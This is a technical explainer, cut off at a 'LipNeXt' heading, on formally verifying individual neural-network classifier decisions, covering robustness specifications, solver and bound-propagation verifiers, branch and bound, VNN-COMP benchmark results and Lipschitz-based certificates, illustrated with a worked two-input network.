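# Formal Verification of Individual Neural Network Decisions at Inference Time

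## What it means to verify a single decision

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system meets a precisely written requirement. Chip makers use it to check circuit designs, and programmers have built a C compiler and an operating system kernel with proofs of correctness. Neural networks are harder to verify this way because nobody writes the rules they follow. Training adjusts a network's parameters until its outputs match a set of examples, and the result is a very long formula with no readable steps.

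A neural network is still a formula, so people can prove things about it, including about one particular output. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) surveys the methods for doing this and opens with an example of why such proofs would be useful. A network correctly classifies a dashboard photograph of a red traffic light, but changing a single pixel to green makes it classify the light as green. An input with a small change that flips the network's answer is called an adversarial example, and the wish to rule out such inputs has driven much of the research.

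### From scores to a decision

A neural network classifier is a function f that takes a list of n numbers, such as pixel intensities or sensor readings, and returns m scores, one for each class. Each layer multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds constants, and applies a simple nonlinear function. This function is often ReLU, max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero. The decision is the class with the highest score. The margin over a competing class is the chosen class's score minus the competitor's, and the decision stays the same as long as every margin is above zero.

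A network with two inputs, x1 and x2, is small enough to check by hand. Its hidden units come from the first layer of a worked example by Kwiatkowska and Zhang:

h1 = max(0, x1 + x2)

h2 = max(0, x1 − x2)

The margin is m = h1 − h2, and the network chooses class A when m is positive and class B otherwise. At the input (0.5, 0.5), h1 is 1 and h2 is 0, so the margin is 1 and the decision is A.

The maximal safe radius, as Kwiatkowska and Zhang call it, is how far the input can move from (0.5, 0.5) before the decision changes. The margin alone does not give this distance, because it is a difference between scores. Computing the exact radius is intractable for realistic networks, so most methods compute a certified radius, a distance within which they can guarantee an unchanged decision, though the true radius may be larger.

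### Writing the property down

"How far" needs a measure of distance, and researchers mostly use either the largest change in any single input (ℓ∞) or straight-line distance (ℓ2). The points within ε of (0.5, 0.5) form a square under ℓ∞ and a disc under ℓ2. Either shape can serve as the perturbation set, the set of altered inputs that a proof has to cover. Another example, from ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), an international standard on formal methods for neural networks, is the set of all images that result from rotating a photograph of a car by up to 5 degrees.

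The perturbation set is half of a specification. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) gives the usual form, a pair of conditions in which Φ describes a region of inputs and Ψ describes acceptable outputs. The verification problem is to determine whether Ψ(f(x)) holds for every x that satisfies Φ. For local robustness, Φ is "within ε of the actual input" and Ψ is "gets the same class as the actual input". The same form can express other properties. For example, Φ could pick out every situation in which another aircraft is dangerously close, and Ψ could forbid the output "no action needed".

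The literature defines local robustness in two ways. Kwiatkowska and Zhang require every nearby input to get the *true* label. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, require every nearby input to get the same label the network gave the original. Both can be checked on a test set, where the true labels are known, but only the second can be checked when a new input arrives in use, because its true label is unknown. From here on, local robustness has the second meaning.

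### Testing, verification and validation

Testing the two-input network gives a margin of 0.8 at (0.6, 0.4), 1 at (0.4, 0.6), and 0.8 at (0.4, 0.4). All three inputs are class A, but these tests don't establish the class of any other input. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) contrasts testing, which checks one input vector, with verification, which covers every input in a region.

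If each input can move by up to 0.1, both lie between 0.4 and 0.6. Then x1 + x2 is at least 0.8, so h1 is at least 0.8, and x1 − x2 is at most 0.2, so h2 is at most 0.2. The margin is therefore at least 0.6 everywhere in the square. This proof covers infinitely many inputs without testing any of them.

Validation asks whether the specification fits the need. In 1984 the software engineer Barry Boehm reduced the difference to a pair of questions, which GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* reproduces. Verification asks "am I building the product right?" and validation asks "am I building the right product?" For the two-input network, validation would mean finding out whether 0.1 is a realistic error for the sensors that supply x1 and x2, and whether A is a sensible answer at (0.5, 0.5) in the first place. The two-line proof has no bearing on either point. The definition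 that NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* takes from the quality standard ISO 9000 likewise ties validation to "a specific intended use or application". (NIST is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.)

Standards bodies and verification researchers use the word "verification" somewhat differently. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025) treats verification as the goal of showing that a product meets its specifications, and testing as one of many evaluation methods, so an engineer can verify a system by testing it. Researchers in formal verification reserve the word for proof. Someone who reads both literatures can easily take "verified" as a stronger claim than it is. The definitions are still not settled. NIST's draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (August 2026) came with a request for public comments on how to define testing,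 evaluation, verification and validation.

### Proved, refuted, unknown

A verification program can return one of three results. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) codes them as 1 when the program has proved robustness, −1 when it has found a nearby input that the network classifies differently, and 0 when it has reached no conclusion.

A single point in the perturbation set where the decision changes is enough to refute the property. Suppose the specification for the two-input network lets each input move by up to 0.6. The perturbation set then includes the point (0.5, −0.1), where h1 is 0.4 and h2 is 0.6. The margin there is −0.2, so the decision is B, and this counterexample makes the property false. Many verifiers work by searching for counterexamples, and they prove the property if they can show that none exists.

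The verdict "unknown" causes most of the practical trouble. Verifiers commonly compute a lower bound on the margin over the whole perturbation set, and if that bound is positive, no input in the set can change the decision. A negative bound is inconclusive, because there may be a counterexample, or the true minimum may be well above zero and the bound too loose to prove it. The verdict can also be "unknown" because the verifier ran out of time.

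A verification method is sound if it never certifies a false property, and complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a counterexample. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answered "unknown" would be sound. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) explains that bounds on the margin are incomplete on their own, and that verifiers reach completeness through branch and bound, which splits an unsettled problem into smaller ones and bounds each separately. The number of smaller problems can grow exponentially, so complete verification can be very slow. Deciding local robustness exactly is NP-complete for general networks, so a complete method is unlikely to be fast on all large ones.

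Soundness matters most to someone relying on a certificate, because an unsound method can certify a decision that a small change would flip, and the user has no way to tell. An incomplete method is a nuisance because it sometimes fails to certify a stable decision.

### Why certificates come one decision at a time

No useful classifier is robust at every input, so we cannot replace the proof for the tiny square around (0.5, 0.5) with a single proof for the whole input space. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2023) gives a short proof of this. A straight line from an input in class a to an input in class b must contain a point where the classifier's answer switches. Inputs of a different class lie arbitrarily close to that point, so the classifier is not robust there for any ε, however small. The only exception is a classifier that gives every input the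 same answer.

Their worked example has one input variable and five training points: 0, 0.3 and 0.4 in class 0, and 0.7 and 1 in class 1. Standard software fits a classifier that gets all five right and switches class at about 0.6946. Checking robustness only at the training points would show the classifier to be robust for every ε below 0.0054, the distance from the switch to the point 0.7. A check at 0.6946 fails for any ε, however small.

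Izza and Marques-Silva conclude from this that efforts at robustness certification are "necessarily futile", and they criticize the field's annual tool competition for sampling its test points from existing datasets. Their objection is correct against the claim that a network is robust, which success at any number of sampled points cannot establish. But it does not apply to a certificate for one decision. In their example, every input within 0.2 of 0.4 gets class 0, whatever happens at 0.6946. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) starts from the same fact about classifiers and draws the more useful lesson that individual outputs should be certified.

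Properties of the whole network are still usable if they are defined less strictly. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) considers only inputs that the network classifies with confidence above a threshold δ, and looks for the smallest δ at which all of them are robust. Other researchers require that the scores at any two nearby inputs differ by no more than a set amount. This is a relational property in the sense of *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026), because it compares separate runs of the network. Izza and Marques-Silva point out that a classifier can meet this requirement and still assign nearby inputs to different classes, because a very small change in the scores can change the class.

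Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, instead add an extra output that means "cannot certify". Their definition requires that no two inputs within ε of each other get different ordinary classes, but the extra output may appear anywhere. A network meets this definition if it abstains whenever it cannot certify its decision at radius ε/2. The midpoint of two certified inputs no more than ε apart lies within ε/2 of both, so it must have the same class as each of them, and the two inputs therefore share a class. Certifying decisions one by one thus gives a guarantee for the whole network. A network that always abstained would also satisfy the definition, so the guarantee is useful only if the network still answers most ordinary inputs.

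### Before deployment and on the live input

Developers can run the same check at different times. Before deployment, they usually run it on a labelled test set and report certified accuracy, the share of inputs that are both correctly classified and certified at a given radius. If a network classifies 90 of 100 test images correctly and the method certifies 60 of those 90, its certified accuracy is 60%. Mangal and colleagues prove that the expected value of this figure is a lower bound on the network's accuracy under any attack that moves inputs by at most ε, provided that inputs with different true labels lie at least 2ε apart and that small changes do not alter the true label. This bound applies to the average over inputs like those in the test set, so it does not establish whether the next image will be both correctly classified and certified.

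A check on the live input answers that question for the one image. In the scheme Mangal and colleagues describe, the system returns the network's decision if the certifier succeeds and abstains otherwise. Suppose an attacker has moved the input by at most ε from an original that the system never receives. If every point within ε of the live input gets the same decision, the original does too, because distance is the same in both directions. The tampering has therefore not changed the decision, and the system does not need to detect whether an attack took place.

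The check cannot show that the decision on the original input was right. *MRCert* (2026), which concerns attacks that paste a small patch onto an image, describes how an attacker could exploit this. If the network already misclassifies the clean image, a patched version can get the same wrong answer and still be certified. Certified accuracy excludes such cases because the test set has labels, but a live check has none. A live check can still produce useful numbers without them. For medical images in which a network marks the pixels that show a polyp, *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) computes how large a change to the image it would take to alter the network's output for at least 90% of those pixels. The calculation doesn't use a doctor's markings.

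The other difference is how much time the verifier has. A developer can leave it running overnight on a test set, but a live system usually needs an answer at once. Mangal and colleagues cite results from 2021 in which leading verifiers took up to five minutes per input on a small network not trained with certification in mind, and still settled at most 80% of cases.

### What a proof about one output can state

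Stability under small changes is the most studied property, but it is only one of the statements that people can prove about an output:

- Stability: every input in the perturbation set gets the same decision as the actual input.
- Compliance with a rule: the output satisfies a written condition, such as an upper limit on a dose.
- Dependence on particular inputs: while certain inputs keep their values, the decision stays the same whatever the others do.
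- Statistical reliability: the output is a set of candidate answers, and the procedure behind it produces sets that contain the true answer at a stated rate, such as 90%. The rate holds over many decisions and does not single out the ones that fail.
- Correct execution: the stated model, run on the stated input, did produce this output.

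## Proving that no nearby input changes the decision

The two-line proof for the network with inputs x1 and x2 covered changes of up to 0.1. Suppose the sensors are less accurate and each input can be off by up to 0.4, so that both can lie anywhere between 0.1 and 0.9. The network still chooses class A everywhere in this larger square, but the same two lines no longer prove it. Verifiers have several ways to prove such cases, which differ mainly in how much computing time they need.

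### Local robustness as a solver problem

A verifier can treat the problem as a search for a counterexample. For the two-input network, a counterexample is a set of numbers that meets all of these conditions:

- 0.1 ≤ x1 ≤ 0.9 and 0.1 ≤ x2 ≤ 0.9
- z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2
- h1 = max(0, z1) and h2 = max(0, z2)
- h1 − h2 ≤ 0

If no numbers meet all the conditions, then no nearby input changes the decision. The conditions are all linear except the two ReLUs, and each ReLU is a choice between two linear cases. For example, either z2 ≥ 0 and h2 = z2, or z2 < 0 and h2 = 0. Choosing a case for every ReLU leaves a linear program, which standard software solves quickly even with many variables.

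In this square z1 is never below 0.2, so h1 always equals z1. Researchers call such a ReLU stable. The other ReLU is unstable because z2 can be anything from −0.8 to 0.8. Its output can be either z2 or 0, and each case requires solving a separate linear program. A network with 300 unstable ReLUs could require up to 2^300 linear programs, or about 2 × 10^90.

Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers handle problems that mix logical choices with arithmetic. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, an SMT solver for ReLU networks that avoids most of the combinations. It extends the simplex method, an algorithm for linear programs. Reluplex treats z2 and h2 as separate variables and at first satisfies only the linear conditions, which may leave a mismatch such as z2 = 0.3 and h2 = 0.5. It repairs the mismatches one at a time and splits a ReLU into its two cases only if repeated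 repairs fail, so many ReLUs are never split.

Katz and colleagues tried Reluplex on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft on turns to avoid collisions. Each network has five inputs, 300 ReLUs and about 13,000 parameters. The ten properties they checked are still a standard test at VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, write that the original runs took from seconds to days and that some never finished. These properties cover fixed regions of flight conditions, so engineers can prove them once, before any aircraft flies. Checking the local robustness of a live decision is the same kind of solver problem, but each input requires a new region.

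The SMT approach is still in use. NeuralSAT, a verifier from George Mason University, records each combination of ReLU cases that leads to a contradiction and skips every later branch containing that combination.

Optimisation software uses a different encoding. Suppose z lies between a negative limit l and a positive limit u. We add a variable a that must be either 0 or 1, and require:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·a, h ≤ z − l·(1 − a)

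With a = 1 these conditions force h = z, and with a = 0 they force h = 0, so they describe the ReLU exactly. A mixed-integer solver can then minimise the margin h1 − h2 over the whole square. The minimum is 0.2, which proves that the decision holds throughout the square and shows how close it comes to changing. The solver works faster when l and u are close to the true range of z, so verifiers compute good limits first. Ladner and colleagues report that the leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, still uses this encoding for smaller networks.

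### Why no method is fast on every network

Katz and colleagues also proved that verification is NP-complete, translating a known hard problem, 3-SAT, into a question about a ReLU network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "p or q or not r", and the problem is to find out whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause. No known algorithm solves all such formulas quickly.

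VNN-COMP has a benchmark built on the same idea, in which a formula with v variables and c clauses becomes a network with v inputs and c + 2v ReLUs. In one construction of that size, each variable is an input between 0 (false) and 1 (true). The clause "p or q or not r" becomes the ReLU max(0, r − p − q), which is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. Inputs like 0.5 have no meaning in the formula, so for each variable p we add max(0, p) − max(0, 2p − 1), which is zero at p = 0 and p = 1 and positive in between.

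The sum of all these terms is the margin of a classifier that chooses class A when the margin is positive. The sum is zero only where the inputs encode an assignment that satisfies every clause. When every input is 0.5, the margin is positive, so the classifier chooses A. That decision is locally robust for ε = 0.5 exactly when the formula has no satisfying assignment. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore also decide quickly whether any 3-SAT formula is satisfiable.

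This result concerns the worst case, and many real cases are easy. Difficulty also depends on how the network is written. ReluSplitter, a program by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen, rewrites a network so that some of its stable ReLUs become unstable. The new network computes the same function, so the same properties hold, but they are harder for verifiers to prove.

### Interval bounds and linear relaxation

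If exact answers take too much computation, a verifier can compute a lower bound on the margin instead. The simplest method is interval bound propagation, which computes the range of each quantity from the ranges in the previous layer. The proof for changes of 0.1 used this method. For changes of 0.4, h1 lies between 0.2 and 1.8 and h2 between 0 and 0.8, so the margin is at least 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. Because this bound is negative, it does not establish whether the decision can change.

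A margin of −0.6 would need h1 = 0.2 and h2 = 0.8 at the same point, but h1 is 0.2 only at (0.1, 0.1) and h2 is 0.8 only at (0.9, 0.1). Intervals are loose because they omit the relationship between quantities that depend on the same inputs. Their advantage is speed, since computing them takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

Linear relaxation keeps part of that connection. CROWN (2018) and DeepPoly (2019) are two well-known versions, and both replace each unstable ReLU with straight lines that lie above and below it. Over the range from −0.8 to 0.8, the line through the ReLU's two endpoints gives h2 ≤ 0.5·z2 + 0.4. Since h1 is exactly x1 + x2, the margin satisfies:

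m ≥ (x1 + x2) − 0.5(x1 − x2) − 0.4 = 0.5·x1 + 1.5·x2 − 0.4

The right-hand side is smallest at x1 = x2 = 0.1, where it equals −0.2. This improves on −0.6 but is still inconclusive.

In a deeper network, the method starts from the margin and substitutes backwards, one layer at a time, until the bound is a formula in the inputs alone. Where a ReLU raises the margin, the method needs a line below the ReLU, and h ≥ α·z is valid for any α between 0 and 1. A refinement called α-CROWN adjusts all these slopes by gradient ascent to get the highest bound it can. It doesn't change the bound for the two-input network, because the only unstable ReLU there lowers the margin.

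For any ε up to 0.5, intervals give a lower bound of 1 − 4ε, linear relaxation gives 1 − 3ε, and the true minimum is 1 − 2ε. So intervals can certify this decision for any ε below 0.25 and linear relaxation for any ε below 1/3, while the decision is stable for any ε below 0.5.

### The single-neuron relaxation barrier

Better lines would not make the proof succeed at 0.4. The smallest convex region that contains the graph of the ReLU between −0.8 and 0.8 is the triangle with corners (−0.8, 0), (0, 0) and (0.8, 0.8). Any convex relaxation that considers only one ReLU and the range of its input has to include this whole triangle, so it has to allow h2 = 0.4 when z2 = 0, although the real ReLU gives 0 there. At (0.1, 0.1), where z2 is 0 and h1 is 0.2, setting h2 to 0.4 makes the margin −0.2.

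In 2019, Hadi Salman and colleagues called this limit a convex relaxation barrier. The mixed-integer encoding has the same limit if the variable a may take any value between 0 and 1. The two upper limits on h2 then average to 0.5·z2 + 0.4, the top edge of the triangle.

A verifier can get past the barrier by using facts about several variables together. Since x1 and x2 are both at least 0.1, h2 cannot exceed x1 − 0.1. With this extra inequality, the margin is at least (x1 + x2) − (x1 − 0.1) = x2 + 0.1, which is at least 0.2, which proves the decision. Such an inequality is called a cutting plane. α,β-CROWN generates cutting planes automatically, but a large network has far too many possible ones to try them all.

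Another way is to shrink the region, as *Clip-and-Verify*, by Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, does with domain clipping. The linear bound above shows that a counterexample would need 0.5·x1 + 1.5·x2 ≤ 0.4. Inside the square, this is possible only if x1 is at most 0.5 and x2 is at most about 0.23. z2 has a narrower range in this smaller rectangle, so the triangle shrinks too, and a second linear relaxation gives a lower bound of 0.1, which completes the proof. The α,β-CROWN team found that clipping cut total running time by more than half on one group of problems, which involve proving that neural controllers are stable (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025).

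### Branch and bound

The most general remedy is to split the unstable ReLU into its two cases and bound each one:

- If x1 ≥ x2, then h2 = x1 − x2 and the margin is 2·x2, which is at least 0.2.
- If x1 < x2, then h2 = 0 and the margin is x1 + x2, which is also at least 0.2.

Every input in the square falls into one of the two cases, so the decision is proved.

Branch and bound repeats this step as needed. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* describes a version in which the verifier keeps a list of open subproblems, starting with only the original one. The verifier takes a subproblem from the list and computes a lower bound on the margin. If the bound is positive, that subproblem is finished. If it is negative, the verifier picks an undecided ReLU and adds the two resulting cases to the list. The proof is complete when the list is empty. If the bound is still negative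 after every ReLU has a fixed case, the property is false.

The subproblems form a tree. For the two-input network it has three nodes, with a bound of −0.2 at the root and 0.2 at each of the two leaves. For the five image classifiers in *Mining Verdict Boundaries*, the listed tree sizes run from 163 to 2,535. The choice of which ReLU to split next strongly affects the size of the tree. When a network has only a few inputs, as ACAS Xu does, splitting the input ranges instead often works better. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, splits inputs on small problems and ReLUs on large ones.

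Modern verifiers are fast mostly because they process many subproblems at once on a graphics processor (GPU). This was difficult at first because the bound for each subproblem has to include conditions such as z2 ≥ 0, and the obvious way to do that is to call a linear-program solver for every subproblem. β-CROWN, the method behind the β in α,β-CROWN, instead adds each condition to the bound as an extra term with an adjustable weight.

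Verifiers can also skip nodes, because bounds usually rise along a path down the tree. *Mining Verdict Boundaries* tested this for α,β-CROWN and found that on 72% to 99% of paths, depending on the network, the bound never fell. The paper's method therefore makes several splits at once, checks whether the bound has become positive, and if so, searches back for the point where it did. On 500 problems, this cut average verification time by 17% to 30%.

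### Training networks that are easier to verify

Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify. Certified training computes bounds, often simple intervals, on the network's outputs over the perturbation set around each example. It then penalises the worst outcome those bounds allow, rather than the error at the example itself as ordinary training does. This tightens the bounds but usually makes the network less accurate on ordinary inputs.

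MTL-IBP, a recent method, eases the trade-off by combining this worst-case penalty with the error on an input found by an attack. Ladner and colleagues give results for six networks trained with it. For each network, α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds per image on 10,000 test images. CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet are collections of small photographs with 10 and 200 classes, respectively. A change of 1/255 is one step on the usual brightness scale.

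| Images and ε | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

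The CIFAR-10 rows show that training for robustness lowers accuracy, since networks trained only for accuracy get well over 90% of these images right. Accuracy drops further when networks must be robust to larger changes, falling below 58% at 8/255.

At 2/255, the wide network is more accurate than the standard one, but its certified accuracy is almost six points lower. The verifier also timed out on about twice as many of its images. If all the timed-out images were classified correctly and robustly, robust accuracy would be 74.6% for the wide network and 72.6% for the standard one. The wide network may well be the more robust of the two, but the verifier is too slow to determine whether it is.

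### What verifiers can solve

VNN-COMP is the best evidence of what verifiers can do, because the organisers run every tool themselves on cloud machines of equal cost. In 2025, eight teams entered and one withdrew. There were 16 regular benchmarks, each chosen by at least half of the participants, and 9 extended ones. Each benchmark's proposer set the time limit for each problem, up to a total of six hours per benchmark. Teams could not change their tools' settings after the organisers published the final test problems.

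A correct proof or a valid counterexample earned 10 points, a wrong answer lost 150, and a timeout or "unknown" scored nothing. One wrong answer cancelled fifteen right ones, so guessing lowered a tool's expected score unless its guesses were nearly always right. Wrong answers still occur, often because of bugs in the verifiers. The organisers then rescaled the points so that the best tool on each benchmark got 100. Kaulen and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN came first in the regular track with 1,566.9 out of a possible 1,600, ahead of NeuralSAT with 1,430.2 and PyRAT with 1,228.4.

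The networks ranged from ACAS Xu to VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The table shows how many problems α,β-CROWN solved on five of the benchmarks, counting both proofs and counterexamples.

| Benchmark (2025) | Parameters | Solved by α,β-CROWN | Time limit per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 of 186 | 116 seconds |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 125 of 200 | 100 seconds |
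| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 129 of 200 | 100 seconds |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 175 of 200 | 100 seconds |
| VGG16 | 138 million | 18 of 18 | at most 20 minutes on average |

Parameter count is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The VGG16 result, which looks the most impressive, uses narrow perturbation sets. Some of its 18 problems let only one pixel change, while others allow changes to more, up to all 150,528 input values. The benchmark's description doesn't give the size of the changes, so the result can't be compared with robustness at, say, 8/255. It shows that verifiers can process a network of this size, but it is much weaker evidence that they can certify the network's decisions against changes that matter.

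The middle rows need a correction in the other direction. For these three benchmarks, the α,β-CROWN team removed images that a basic version of CROWN could already verify, so an ordinary image would be easier to verify on average than the ones in the test.

The organisers presented the results of the 2026 competition in Lisbon on July 24. It had 24 regular and 6 extended benchmarks. α,β-CROWN won again, solving 3,164 of the 3,373 regular problems, or 94%. Vibecheck, a newcomer, came second with 3,108. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems, proving that the property held in 139 and finding counterexamples in the other 47.

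SuperSimple, another 2026 entry, gives a rough idea of what branch and bound contributes. This deliberately basic tool by Konstantin Kaulen first runs an attack to look for a counterexample, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN without splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples, compared with 1,182 for α,β-CROWN, but only 544 proofs, compared with 1,982. Some of that difference comes from hardware, because SuperSimple ran without a GPU, and its results cover only 17 of the 24 benchmarks. It still makes sense that leaving out splitting would reduce proofs more than counterexamples, because an attack needs to find only one bad point.

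### Solving time and decision time

These time limits are long for a live system. A camera that records 30 frames per second would record 3,000 more images during a 100-second limit. The limit for the certified-training networks was ten times longer, and α,β-CROWN still failed to settle 5% of the 60,000 cases.

ACAS Xu is a more favourable case. On the first problems in the 2025 results, α,β-CROWN took about eight seconds and nnenum, a verifier from Stony Brook University, took less than two. Much of this may be start-up time, which the organisers measured at 6.0 and 0.9 seconds respectively. A verifier that was already running would avoid that delay on each decision. But the ACAS Xu networks are tiny, with five inputs, so these times are a poor guide to how long verification would take for image classifiers.

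For a live decision on a larger network, the realistic option is usually to compute a bound once, using intervals or a linear relaxation, and abstain if it is negative. This works best on a network with certified training, where simple bounds succeed more often. If time remains, branch and bound can run, and reusing parts of earlier proofs may save some work. The running time of branch and bound is hard to predict, so the system needs a fixed time limit and a safe fallback for when the verifier reaches it.

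## Certifying a decision from its margin and a Lipschitz bound

A live system could avoid this wait if most of the proof were the same for every input. Suppose a decision has a margin of 1, and no margin in the network can change by more than 2 for each unit of distance the input moves. The input must then move at least 0.5 before the margin can reach zero. The 2 is a Lipschitz bound on the margin, and it depends only on the network's weights.

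Certification therefore has two stages. Before deployment, a program computes a Lipschitz bound L for the margin between each pair of classes. When a live input arrives, the network computes its scores as usual, and the certifier checks for every competing class that:

margin > L × ε

If all these checks succeed, no input within ε changes the decision. The checks take almost no time, and the certifier that Tobler and colleagues built needs only the scores, the stored bounds and ε, not the input.

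Even a large margin cannot certify a decision without a Lipschitz bound. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) compares two networks on one CIFAR-10 photograph. An ordinary network had a margin of 10.2, but changing the photograph by about 0.07 in Euclidean distance was enough to reduce that margin to zero. A network built to have a small Lipschitz bound had a certified radius of about 0.24.

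### Deriving the bound

Tobler and colleagues derive L one layer at a time, using Euclidean distance. The spectral norm ‖W‖ of a weight matrix W is the largest factor by which W stretches any vector, so two inputs a distance d apart are at most ‖W‖ × d apart after multiplication by W. The layer then adds the same constants to both results, which leaves the distance between them unchanged. ReLU cannot increase the distance either, because max(0, a) and max(0, b) are never further apart than a and b. Each hidden layer therefore multiplies the distance by at most the spectral norm of its weight matrix.

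In the output layer, each class has a row of weights that turns the hidden units into its score. The margin between classes j and i depends on the difference between their rows, r_j − r_i. It changes by at most the length of that difference times the change in the hidden units. For a network with n layers, this gives:

L = ‖W1‖ × ‖W2‖ × … × ‖W(n−1)‖ × ‖r_j − r_i‖

The first layer of the two-input network has rows (1, 1) and (1, −1). It stretches every vector by a factor of √2, so its spectral norm is √2. The scores for classes A and B are h1 and h2, so the output rows are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their difference, (1, −1), has length √2. The Lipschitz bound is therefore √2 × √2 = 2. The margin at (0.5, 0.5) is 1, so the certified radius is 1/2 = 0.5.

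This is also the true radius. At (0.5, 0), which is exactly 0.5 away, both hidden units equal 0.5 and the margin is zero.

The result is worse under ℓ∞ (the largest change in any one input). The same derivation gives a factor of 2 for each layer, so L is 4 and the certified radius is 0.25, the same as with interval bounds. Leino and colleagues also found that the product of layer norms is loose under ℓ∞. Lipschitz certificates are therefore mostly used for Euclidean distance, while bound propagation is the usual choice for ℓ∞.

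### When the product is loose

The bound is exact in this example because the first layer is √2 times an orthogonal matrix. Orthogonal matrices preserve distances, so this layer stretches all directions equally, including the one that affects the margin most. Both ReLUs are also active between (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0), so they pass on the whole change.

Suppose the hidden units were these instead:

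h1 = max(0, 10·x1 + x2)

h2 = max(0, 10·x1 − x2)

At (0.5, 0.5) they equal 5.5 and 4.5, so the margin is still 1. The nearest point with zero margin is still (0.5, 0), so the true radius is 0.5. But this layer stretches the x1 direction by √200, or about 14.1, so the bound rises to √200 × √2 = 20. The certified radius falls to 0.05, a tenth of the true radius.

The product is too high because it assumes that the direction the first layer stretches most is also the one the output row responds to most. Here the output row subtracts h2 from h1, which cancels the large 10·x1 terms while both units are active. The exact Lipschitz constant of this margin is about 10, which applies where h2 is zero and nothing cancels.

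Even the exact constant would certify a radius of only about 0.1, because it has to hold for every possible input. A local bound has to hold only near the actual input, so it would certify a larger radius. Within 0.4 of (0.5, 0.5) the margin is 2·x2, so a local bound of 2 certifies that whole disc. But the verifier has to compute a new local bound for each live input.

Scaling the weights down doesn't increase the certified radius. Dividing the first layer by √200 reduces its spectral norm to 1 but shrinks the margin by the same factor, so the radius is still 0.05. Depth makes the bound much looser. If the bound for each of 20 layers is twice as high as it needs to be, their product is about a million times too high.

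### Globally robust networks

Leino and colleagues dealt with this in 2021 by training networks to have a small global bound. Their networks have an extra output that means "cannot certify", and its score is the highest competing score plus L × ε. For the two-input network at (0.5, 0.5), that score is 0.6 when ε is 0.3. This is below class A's score of 1, so the network answers A. When ε is 0.6, the extra output's score is 1.2, so the network abstains.

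During training, the extra output counts as a class that is never correct. Ordinary training therefore penalises the network for correct answers it cannot certify as well as for wrong ones, which discourages unnecessarily steep changes in the scores.

On CIFAR-10 with ε = 36/255, the method reached a certified accuracy of 58.4%, compared with 51.3% for the best earlier method whose guarantee does not depend on chance. Randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to the input, reached 64.2%, but its certificates hold only with high probability. The globally robust network had an ordinary accuracy of 77.0%, while a network with standard training had 85.7% but a certified accuracy of zero. Certifying all 10,000 test images took 0.4 seconds on one graphics card. One earlier method took about 42 minutes.

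The bound for this network was 15.8, and a search for the steepest change found a rate of 11.0, so the exact constant lies between the two. If the constant were 11.0, certified accuracy would rise to about 64%. Leino and colleagues also proved that for any finite set of inputs that one network can certify with local bounds, some other network gives the same answers and certifies them all with a global bound. The theorem does not show that training will find that network. All these certificates assume that the program computes a true upper bound, which the original code did not always do.

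### Keeping the layers orthogonal

Later designs remove much of the looseness by making the layers orthogonal. A square matrix W is orthogonal if WᵀW is the identity matrix. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, give the short proof that such a matrix preserves length:

‖Wx‖² = xᵀWᵀWx = xᵀx = ‖x‖²

The spectral norm of an orthogonal matrix is exactly 1, and so is that of any product of orthogonal matrices. Adding orthogonal layers therefore does not raise the Lipschitz bound, and no orthogonal layer shrinks the differences between inputs that later layers use to produce a large margin.

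An ordinary training step breaks the orthogonality of the weights. Brau and colleagues describe several remedies. Parseval networks, from 2017, add a penalty that pulls WᵀW towards the identity, but this makes the layers only approximately orthogonal. Many later methods train an unrestricted matrix θ and convert it to an orthogonal one, for example with the matrix exponential exp(θ − θᵀ). For a 2 × 2 matrix, the result is a rotation, and training adjusts its angle.

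This conversion has to run for every layer at every training step, and it is even harder for convolutions, the layers that slide a small filter across an image. Both problems helped keep certified networks small, usually 32 million parameters or fewer.

### LipNeXt

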